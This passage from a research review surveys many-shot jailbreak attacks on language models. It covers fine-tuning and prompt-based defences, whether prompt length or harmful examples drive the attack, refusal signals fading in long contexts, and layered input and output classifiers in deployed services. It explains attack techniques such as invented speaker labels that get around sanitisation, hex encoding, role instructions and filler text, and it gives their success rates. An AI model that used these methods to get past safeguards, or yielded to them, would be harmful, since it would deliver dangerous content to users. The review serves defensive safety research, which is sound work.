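They then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final reply was always harmless. After more than a billion tokens of this training, they tested the model with up to 30 examples. The intercept had risen again, but the exponent had hardly changed.

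Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers took an early version of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. A scoring model penalised harmful replies. The exponent stayed the same even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. Raising the floor K could also have stopped the attack, but neither method raised it noticeably.

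After the supervised training, adding more examples of an assistant behaving well no longer made a good answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful examples still made good answers less likely.

The size of the delay depends on the exponent, α. If the floor is zero, training that triples C forces the attacker to use 9 times as many examples when α is 0.5 and 243 times as many when α is 0.2. Anil and colleagues accepted that the delay might be enough for a model with a fixed context window. They doubted that it would last, because combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers the intercept again and shortens the required prompt according to the same formula. In their public summary, they wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

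These experiments measured only the likelihood that the models assigned to harmful answers, so they do not show how often the specially trained models would have given a harmful reply, or how many examples an attacker would have needed.

### Training with altered role markers

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which an assistant answered 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulted the user 8 to 65 times. Each attack ended with an appropriate reply, and they trained the model to match only that reply, so it did not learn to imitate the bad answers before it. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

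Half of the attacks used Llama's real role markers. The other half placed the fake conversation inside a single user message, with invented labels for the two speakers. An attacker could use such labels to get around input sanitisation, which removes only the real markers.

They tested the model on four sets of 100 attacks, three of harmful questions and one of insults. The insults and one set of harmful questions were new items from the same sources as the training data. The other two sets came from different sources. The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. Each prompt contained 48 examples, or 28 in the third set of harmful questions.

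| Test set | Original model, real markers | Original model, invented labels | Trained model, real markers | Trained model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Ratings from a second judge, GPT-4, mostly matched the first judge's. The largest difference was on insults with invented labels, where GPT-4 rated 46% of the original model's replies as appropriate.

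Input sanitisation alone stopped the harmful-question attacks but not the insult attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because such a small model could not make sense of the invented labels. This is plausible, since changing the labels had seemed to make the insult attack more effective on Claude 2.0, a more capable model. Sanitisation may therefore protect a strong model less than the table suggests.

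The slopes are more relevant to the disagreement with Anil and colleagues. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as the prompt grows. With real markers, the trained model had slopes of 0.010 and 0.002 on the two unfamiliar sets of harmful questions and 0.001 on insults, so extra examples no longer helped the attack. On the set from the same source as the training data, the slope was still negative, at −0.011 with real markers and −0.013 with invented labels. The original model's slope on that set was −0.022 with invented labels, so training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

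Ackerman and Panickssery used the remaining slope to estimate how many examples the attack would need to work again. On this set, jailbreaks seemed to begin when the average negative log-likelihood per token fell to about 1, which has a logarithm of 0. With 48 examples, the logarithm was 0.03 for the trained model, and it fell by about 0.011 with each doubling of the number of examples. It would therefore reach 0 after two or three more doublings, which they put at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

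That is four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a 128,000-token window, so by their own estimate the attack could start working again well within the model's real limit. The estimate is rough because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 examples. Longer prompts would have tested it directly. Other researchers have run such prompts on Llama models, including prompts with 512 examples in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025).

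### The cost to ordinary use

A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing too much, so Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the trained model on 200 harmless requests that looked harmful and 200 harmful ones. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

They tested in-context learning with the task that uses rows of ones and zeros, and the trained model did about as well as the original. This is encouraging, since Anil and colleagues had worried that a defence might damage in-context learning. But the test is fairly lenient, because the training data included number puzzles meant to protect that ability. Tasks unlike anything in the training data, such as learning a new writing style from examples, would have been more informative.

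The training changed conversation more subtly. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions scored by GPT-4, the trained model averaged 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference that could easily be chance. In side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies. On a sample of real users' chats, Claude chose the original's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22% of the time. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Its refusals were better because they addressed the particular request, while the original gave a short stock reply. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce the change in style.

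They also tried a version of the training that included the bad answers in the fake conversations. It flattened the slopes even more, and the model still did well in their tests. They abandoned this version because it might have taught the model to behave badly in situations they had not tested.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels in their training data. They write that a model trained without the labels did not generalise beyond its training set. Their main results do not include such a model, so it is hard to tell how much the labels contributed.

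The length of the prompts may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, well beyond what the model had seen. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers and 65 of insults, but tested on no more than 48, so no test attack was longer than those in training. A flat line over that range is an improvement, but it does not show that the line would stay flat at 500 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery consider a later change of slope unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw none with hundreds of examples. But those longer tests were on models without this special training, so they reveal little about where its protection ends.

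Some theoretical work supports training on short attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies a different jailbreak, in which an attacker adds an optimised string of tokens to the end of a request. It concludes that defending against strings of length M requires training only on strings whose length grows as √M. If the same rule held for many-shot prompts, training on prompts with tens of examples might protect against prompts with thousands. Nobody has shown that it does, and the unchanged exponent in the 2024 experiments is a reason for doubt.

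Model size is another possible reason. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and Anthropic has not published the sizes of its models. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small models of five random processes on just one process, then used examples to try to bring back the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before they stopped returning to the other processes. If the same is true of safety training, 4,000 examples might be enough for an 8B model and too few for a much larger one. But the largest model Arora and colleagues tested had only about 114 million parameters, so this is a hint at most.

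The results also conflict less than the two conclusions suggest. A higher intercept can stop an attack at 48 examples even if the exponent stays the same. On the set of harmful questions where the slope remained negative, the share of appropriate replies still rose from 56% to 98%. Both studies therefore support training as protection against short and medium-length prompts. They differ on whether it can also protect against very long ones, and neither tested a specially trained model on prompts with hundreds of examples.

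### Meta's account of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 family, describes fine-tuning on conversations in which a safe reply follows a series of unsafe ones. According to Meta, this training "effectively" neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

The evidence for this is limited. The published safety results focus on the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce them because the tests are internal. Meta did not measure false refusals on the many-shot test. The final question in that test was also unrelated to the examples, and this kind of mismatch had weakened the attack on most topics in the Anthropic study.

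Independent tests of the smallest Llama 3.1 model conflict with a general claim that Meta's method worked. When Ackerman and Panickssery attacked this model before training it themselves, 44% of its replies to one set of harmful questions were inappropriate, and it insulted the user almost every time. Arora and colleagues found that Meta's instruction tuning had lowered only the starting weight of harmful behaviour in this model, which is close to Anil and colleagues' result for the intercept. Meta's method may have worked better on the 405B model, or Meta's test may have been too easy.

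### Later training methods

Some newer methods do not need examples of the attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes one that disturbs a model's internal activity in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. A many-shot attack combined with another jailbreak succeeded 16.5% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B, 3.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 0% after the new method. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Llama 3 8B has a window of about 8,000 tokens, so this experiment does not cover very long prompts either.

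In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that train a model on harmful multi-turn conversations. The methods reduced the success rate of a many-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B, measured on HarmBench requests, from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%. After training with the more effective method, the model refused 28% of harmless requests on one test, up from 9%, and 17% on another, up from 8%. Both methods also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge. These side effects are much larger than those Ackerman and Panickssery reported, perhaps because the methods were not designed for many-shot prompts.

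The same attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues reached these models through developer interfaces, so the lower rates could reflect better training, separate filters or both. The role of filters is clearer in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), where prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's filters blocked them before they reached the model. That result therefore provides no evidence about the model's training.

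### Changing the prompt instead

A company can also defend a model without retraining it. A short context window would prevent the attack, but it would also stop ordinary users from entering long inputs. Anil and colleagues tried adding text to the prompt before passing it to Claude 2.0. One defence added 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. The other added a written warning before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final question. With 205 examples in the attack, the refusals cut the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warnings cut it to 2%.

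The paper's main text presents these as results for questions about deception, but an appendix describes a test on 256 questions from all the topics. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment 205 examples without any defence succeeded on 73% of the deception questions and 59% of questions on average, and 59% is closer to 61%.

The researchers did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use and left that check for later work. The warnings did tell Claude that the question might be harmless, but a model that treated every long prompt as suspicious would also have scored well on this test. The researchers also did not adapt the attack prompts to get around the warnings.

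The position of the added text may explain much of the difference between the two defences. The refusals came before an attack of up to 70,000 tokens, whereas the reminder came just before Claude's reply. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position by adding one harmful question and its refusal to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when they placed the refusal at the start, 42.5% when they placed it in the middle and 4.2% when they placed it after the final question. Placing it at the end still worked against attacks with up to 256 examples. It barely changed the model's scores on general tests, and false refusals on one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

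The paper gives 63.5% as the rate without a defence for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another. This hardly affects the comparison, because the rates for 32 and 64 examples are both far above 4.2%.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of their defence is less convincing. They argue that harmful examples act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning, gradually shifting the model's internal activity at the final question, and that the refusal shifts it back. But models like Llama process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the question cannot change the activity at the question. It can only affect later computation, including the model's reply. A simpler explanation is that the model is continuing a conversation whose most recent answer was a refusal.

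Defences at the start of a prompt may also weaken for reasons unrelated to harmful examples. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety instructions in the system message against other jailbreaks. The instructions worked well in short prompts, but in long ones the model was less safe with them than without them. Changing the model's internal activity at every token worked at every length tested. Ackerman and Panickssery had less success changing internal activity to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. The change either had no effect on the attack or disrupted the model's normal use of the prompt, depending on its strength.

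## 2025: is it the examples or the length of the prompt?

Most of the many-shot experiments so far changed the number of examples and the length of the prompt together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. If the attack works through in-context learning, it depends on the harmful examples. But if long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, an attacker could use any text, and training a model to ignore harmful examples would miss part of the problem.

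In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the prompt's length. They concluded that length matters most and that harmless or even meaningless text can replace the harmful examples, but their detailed results support only part of this.

### Filling the prompt with different text

The main tests used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Kim and colleagues prepared several kinds of filler, each about 128,000 tokens long, and used as much of it as a test required. One kind consisted of harmful questions with harmful answers, another of harmless questions and answers, and a third of equal parts of both. Others repeated a single example, used "lorem ipsum" (the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text),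 or consisted of ordinary essays.

Each prompt opened with an instruction, followed by the filler and then one of 50 harmful questions. One version of the instruction was neutral and two pushed the model to misbehave, including one that gave it a role without restrictions. All the comparisons between kinds of filler used that version. The researchers ran each test five times, shuffling the examples, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

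### The number of examples

To separate the number of examples from the length of the prompt, the researchers made three harmful sets with examples of different sizes. These are the success rates on Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent, with the number of examples in brackets:

| Approximate prompt length in tokens | Long examples (about 1,000 tokens each) | Medium examples (about 250) | Short examples (about 64) |
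|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.0 (8) | 2.0 (32) | 68.0 (128) |
| 16,000 | 2.0 (16) | 1.3 (64) | 53.5 (256) |
| 32,000 | 2.0 (32) | 4.2 (128) | 22.5 (512) |
| 64,000 | 3.0 (64) | 4.0 (256) | 30.7 (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88.3 (128) | 84.8 (512) | 80.0 (2,048) |

The bottom row is the best evidence that prompt length matters. All three sets succeeded at least 80% of the time, although one had 16 times as many examples as another. The number of examples does not determine the result, since 128 of them gave 68.0%, 4.2% or 88.3% depending on their size. Prompt length does not determine it either, because at every shorter length in the table the short examples worked far better than the others.

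With medium examples, the jump at full length appeared on only two of the six models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On Qwen, the rate rose from 6.8% at half the length to 86.6% at full length. The other four models stayed below 15% at full length, and two of them never complied.

These models support at most 128,000 tokens, so the jump at that length could be a breakdown near the edge of the context window. A test of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a much larger window, fits this explanation. With its filters switched off, the model complied 46.4% of the time after four harmful examples and 31.1% after 512, with no jump at the end.

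### Harmless and meaningless text

The next table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded to different kinds of filler. Without any filler, it complied about 3% of the time.

| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 84.8 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| Harmless questions and answers | 89.5 | 44.5 | 1.0 | 33.1 |
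| Meaningless questions and answers | 60.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| One harmful example, repeated | 18.8 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 79.1 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 52.0 | 68.4 | 32.4 | 84.5 |
| Essays | 20.7 | 91.3 | 46.7 | 14.7 |
| Meaningless prose | 47.3 | 56.0 | 28.0 | 95.3 |

With 50 questions, a success rate near 85% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the larger differences. Harmful examples were unnecessary when the attack already included the role instruction. At 2,000 tokens, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time with harmless examples and 4.0% with harmful ones.

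However, this is hard to describe as an effect of length. A single harmless example of about 250 tokens raised the rate from 3% to 83%, but 128 such examples brought it back down to 1%. At full length, the rate still varied with the kind of filler, from 14.7% with essays to 95.3% with meaningless prose. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples worked better than harmful ones on the Llama models at every length, but on this model, at 32,000 tokens, harmful examples worked better.

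Content also mattered on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At full length, prompts with varied harmful examples succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a single harmless example repeated and 0.8% for a single harmful example repeated. If length were the main cause, these three rates should have been similar.

Kim and colleagues also compared sets of harmful examples on single topics and concluded that the topic has little influence. On Llama 3.1 70B at full length, the rates ranged from 42.8% for discrimination to 100% for crime. The mixed set did worse than four of the six single-topic sets, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that variety helped the attack carry over to a new topic. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the source of the examples, because theirs came mostly from public datasets and the earlier ones came from a model without safety training.

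### The model before instruction tuning

One comparison supports in-context learning, which predicts that harmful examples will work better than harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. On the finished chat model, harmless examples worked better, succeeding up to 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for harmful ones.

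Fine-tuning may therefore have suppressed the model's response to harmful examples without making it safer on other kinds of prompt. If so, the results for the finished models are poor evidence of how the attack works on a model without such training. However, the comparison covers only one small model. Its low rate with harmless examples is also hard to interpret, because a model without safety training has little reason to refuse and may have given answers that did not address the request.

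### How much of this conflicts with the Anthropic study?

The role instruction accounts for some of the surprising results. With two harmful examples, Llama 3.1 70B complied 49% of the time under that instruction and never under the neutral one. The jump at full length did not depend on the role instruction, since compliance still reached 78.0% on this model and 92.0% on Qwen 2.5 7B under the neutral one. But the neutral tests used only harmful examples, so the study does not show that harmless filler would work without an instruction to misbehave.

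The choice of questions probably also exaggerates the effect of adding filler, though it doesn't obviously favor one kind of filler over another. Kim and colleagues dropped every question that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o had answered under the neutral instruction without filler. This removed ambiguous questions, but it also set the starting answer rate near zero, so changes to the prompt could turn borderline refusals into answers but could rarely do the reverse.

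As the judge, GPT-4o was told mainly to decide whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so the success rates are weak evidence of how useful the answers were. GPT-4o judged 96% of a sample of 500 replies correctly, but those came from existing datasets, and replies written after 128,000 tokens of filler may be stranger and harder to judge.

Meta's training against many-shot attacks might have made the Llama models more cautious after a few harmful examples. That would explain why Llama 3.1 70B went from 49% with two harmful examples to 4% with eight, and why harmless examples worked better at that length. It would not explain why harmless examples also lost their effect as the prompt grew.

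Ackerman and Panickssery, among others, had more success with harmful examples on Llama 3.1 8B than Kim and colleagues did. In Kim and colleagues' tests with medium examples, the model never complied after four or more, even with the role instruction. The speaker labels may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used the plain words "User" and "Assistant", and Ackerman and Panickssery had found that the attack rarely worked on this model without Llama's real role markers. If that is the reason, Kim and colleagues underestimate what harmful examples can do.

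The power law describes the likelihood of harmful answers, so it can also be correct when the success rate of attacks does not rise steadily. Kim and colleagues measured this likelihood on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it rose steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero.

The studies disagree about whether attack success itself rises steadily as the prompt gets longer and whether the examples have to be harmful. Anil and colleagues saw a fairly steady rise on Claude 2.0 but did not test harmless filler of the same length. In-context learning could therefore explain the attack on Claude 2.0, while some newer models also have a separate weakness near the end of their context windows.

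### Harmless text on the same subject

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested harmless text without a role instruction. They combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, machine-written passages about the subject of each request, which did not contain the answer. A classifier counted a reply as a success only if it carried out the request. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

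| Model | Request alone | With harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 28.8 | 50.0 |

On the Llama and Qwen models, harmless text clearly helped the attack. On Gemini, harmful examples added 27 points, while harmless text added only about 6, which could be chance with 80 requests. On Mistral, the many-shot attack did much worse than no attack, which suggests the long prompt confused the model. Harmless text also made Mistral refuse less often, but the model did not give more harmful answers.

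Shah and colleagues describe length as a primary cause of the weakness, but their control experiment makes that doubtful. On Llama 3.1 8B, text unrelated to the request had much less effect than text on the same subject. They suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the request. Another possibility is that a long educational passage makes a harmful request look like part of someone's studies, which length alone would not do.

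Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used meaningless prose to get the same model to comply up to 42% of the time. They included the role instruction and Shah and colleagues did not, so both results can be right. Unrelated filler might have little effect unless another jailbreak has already made the model less likely to refuse.

Shah and colleagues also found that, with 20,000 tokens of harmless text in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was safest when the request came last. They advise developers to put the user's request after any long material. The request's position cannot explain the jump that Kim and colleagues saw at full length, because their questions already came last. Shah and colleagues' result fits the earlier finding that a refusal placed after the final question protects a model better than one at the start.

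### Why a longer prompt might weaken a refusal

One explanation is dilution. A model divides a limited amount of attention among the tokens in its prompt, so additional text can reduce the influence of the tokens that make a request look harmful. In Anthropic's explanation of the power law, the start of the prompt similarly loses influence on a simplified attention head. But dilution does not require the added text to show an assistant complying.

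In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect inside Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. They found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing the pattern raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%, so the pattern helps cause refusals.

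The researchers then measured the refusal signal after between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of harmless puzzle-solving. The longer the reasoning, the weaker the signal became for harmful requests, while it barely changed for harmless ones. This is direct evidence of a refusal signal fading with length. However, the added text was reasoning about a puzzle, which the model may process differently from a document or a list of examples supplied by a user.

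To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 configurations of safety classifiers on harmful passages in inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when harmless Wikipedia text filled the extra space, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when copies of the harmful passage filled it. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking proportion of harmful text, and a smaller part from length.

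In six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell three- to fivefold while the input grew 128-fold. The models evidently still gave the passage a disproportionate share of their attention, but not enough to detect it reliably. Hiding everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing the classifiers an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%.

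These classifiers only label text, and a chat model that has to answer a request may behave differently. Dilution should also weaken refusals steadily as the filler grows, but with Llama 3.1 70B most kinds of filler worked at a few thousand tokens, much less well at 32,000 and then often worked again at 128,000. Something else must have contributed, such as training against many-shot attacks or the limit of the context window.

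### Refusals in newer models

Tests of more recent models suggest that length alone has little effect on most of them. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 plainly worded harmful requests inside the text of unrelated books and tested 15 models. The average share of requests that the models did not fully comply with was 100% without added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, while the other 14 models averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens.

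Some of these replies may have been safe only because the model overlooked the request. In a harmless version of the test, one of OpenAI's open-weight models found the instruction 95% of the time without filler and 75% of the time with 64,000 tokens. The models did much worse when they had to infer a harmful request from scattered hints. They avoided full compliance 55% of the time without filler and 42% with 64,000 tokens, so most of the weakness was there before the prompt became long.

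Longer prompts can make some models refuse more often and others less. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful tasks that required software tools, with up to 200,000 random tokens added to the prompt. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 still refused most of the tasks.

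A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make the models more dangerous, because with 200,000 added tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have had little to do with safety, since its performance on harmless tasks fell by half. Random tokens are an extreme kind of filler, and these models may have failed to parse the task at all.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that at first refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply as a simulated user kept pressing them. In one experiment, the share of safe replies fell from almost all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh turn. As the conversation grew longer, it also filled with harmful requests and partial concessions, and the researchers do not attribute the decline to accumulated context alone.

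The most direct recent evidence that harmful examples matter comes from Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They tested models that accept both images and text, using eight examples each time and changing only how many were harmful. In the text version, raising the number of harmful examples from two to eight increased the attack's success rate from 12.2% to 35.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 16.5% to 40.1% on Gemini 3.5. With no examples, the rates were 10.8% and 19.3%, so eight mostly harmless examples made little difference.

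Drawing the harmful examples from eight categories instead of one also raised the rate, from 26.2% to 41.9% on GPT-5.4. This supports Anil and colleagues' view of the value of variety and contradicts Kim and colleagues'. But the researchers artificially altered the inputs to strengthen the attack, and some harmless examples may have shown refusals, which would have weakened it. They also used no more than 12 examples, far fewer than a many-shot attack, so length could still have a separate effect in longer prompts.

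## Filters and other checks in deployed services, 2025 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far tested models with few filters, or could not separate the filters' effect from the model's. A deployed chatbot usually also has checks that run before and after the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described filters that Anthropic built and measured their drawbacks, but left out some details for security reasons. The sequence below is simplified because services use different checks.

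### From the message to the reply

The first check applies only to the form of a message. Ordinary software can remove role markers that a user has typed and reject prompts above a certain length. Both measures target the many-shot attack and add almost no delay or computation. But a strict length limit would also block anyone who pastes in a long contract, and an attacker can replace the markers with invented labels.

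Another program can look for hex, Base64 and other public encodings and decode them before a classifier reads the message. This could fix a weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which blocked no harmful requests in hex. Decoding takes almost no time, but the program will sometimes decode things that were never text. For example, the web colour 4A6F79 decodes to "Joy". It is safer to give the classifier both the original message and the decoded version.

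Decoding alone does not make encrypted text readable, because decryption requires a key. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers at the security firm Adversa AI had used encrypted prompts to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.

An input classifier then estimates whether the prompt asks for something harmful. It can catch a hex request once the text is decoded, and a many-shot prompt because the harmful examples are unencoded. But it has to process everything the user sends, which is usually much longer than the reply. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of reply, so checking the input meant processing about 32 times as many tokens as checking the reply. The check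 also delays the reply if the model waits for the result.

Chen, Wu and Hu found that long inputs can also hide harmful text, but a prompt full of harmful examples should be easier to catch because most of its text is harmful.

The next check is the model's own refusal. Safety training can stop a hex-encoded request if the training carries over to the decoded text, and it can stop a many-shot attack if the model does not continue the prompt's pattern of compliance. Warning text around the prompt also takes effect at this stage. The check adds little computation because the model has to read the prompt anyway, although reasoning about a request before answering takes time. The model can mistakenly refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

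An output classifier checks the model's reply and can stop both attacks, because neither succeeds unless the model writes something harmful. Replies are usually short, so this check takes relatively little compute. But chatbots often display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the classifier must either score unfinished text or delay the answer. Anthropic's classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply when the score passes a threshold. A false positive can therefore cut off a harmless answer partway through.

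The company can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, mainly to limit repeated attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, suspending the account after ten independent attempts keeps the chance of at least one success to about 10%. Monitoring does not have to delay replies, but the company has to store conversations and sometimes review them. The company may also suspend security researchers, whose work can look like an attack.

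Blocked messages are a useful signal for this kind of monitoring. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up to the 2025 study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted only users who had more than 5% of their messages blocked, to exclude people who had joined the test for reasons other than attacking the model. Their final system blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundredth of that threshold.

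### Two harmless requests

Suppose a user writes "Translate into French: 47 6F 6F 64 20 6D 6F 72 6E 69 6E 67". The message is short and contains no role markers, so it passes the first check. The decoder turns the twelve pairs into "Good morning". The input classifier checks both versions and flags neither as harmful. The model decodes the text itself and replies "Bonjour", which the output classifier allows. The account's history now contains one encoded message, which isn't suspicious, because programmers often work with hex.

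Without the decoder, the input classifier would have to interpret hex itself. If it could not, the company could either block all hex, including hex from programmers who need help with a file, or allow all of it and rely on the later checks.

Suppose a shop pastes in 200 customer emails, each followed by the department that should answer it, and then a new email to sort. At about 300 tokens per example, the prompt is about 60,000 tokens long. The fields are labelled "Email" and "Department", so there are no role markers to remove, and nothing needs decoding. If the length limit allows the prompt, the input classifier has to process about three times as much text as in an average input to establish that it is harmless. The model follows the pattern and replies "Deliveries", so the output classifier has only one word to check.

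This prompt has the same structure as a many-shot attack. A rule against prompts with more than 100 examples would block both the shop and an attacker, so a useful input check has to depend on what the examples contain.

### Why the question's wording does not affect an output check

An output classifier that reads only the reply does not depend on how the user wrote the question. Let x be the prompt, y the reply, f(y) the classifier's score and t the threshold for blocking. The probability that a harmful reply reaches the user is

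P(harm | x) = Σ P(y | x) × [f(y) < t]

The sum runs over all harmful replies, and the bracket is 1 if the score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The prompt affects only P(y | x), the probability that the model writes a particular reply. Hex encoding or hundreds of examples can make harmful replies much more likely, but the classifier's decision about a given reply doesn't depend on the prompt.

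Hex encoding can still help an attacker when a service filters the model's replies. In Gu and Liu's test of Llama 3.1 70B, writing the topic in hex raised the success rate from 2% to 94%. If an output classifier caught 95% of the harmful replies in both cases, the rates would fall to 0.1% and 4.7%, so hex would still make success 47 times as likely.

The argument also assumes that the reply is in plain text, but the basic Base64 attack of 2023 worked best when the reply was also in Base64. Software can decode such a reply before the classifier reads it, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that Base64 can be understood without the prompt. Some other disguised replies make sense only alongside the prompt, so a classifier that sees only the reply may miss them.

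### The classifiers of 2025

Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The chemical weapons version, for instance, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.

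The researchers then used a model without refusal training to write questions on these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded the results, applied known jailbreaks to them, and used a model to generate further attacks, some with long prompts. They added harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the list and generate new training data.

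Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all or nearly all harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues consider such a method especially dangerous because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers about many steps. The test had ten questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

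The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. But this version would have been unusable on a public website because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

The researchers also used a random 10% of the participants' prompts to compare the layers of protection:

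| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the input classifier made the largest difference and safety training contributed little. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had softened many of their questions to get past the filters, so the answers were no longer seriously harmful.

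The second version used a smaller and cheaper model for the classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. The 86% starting rate was much higher than the one in the table, partly because the researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training.

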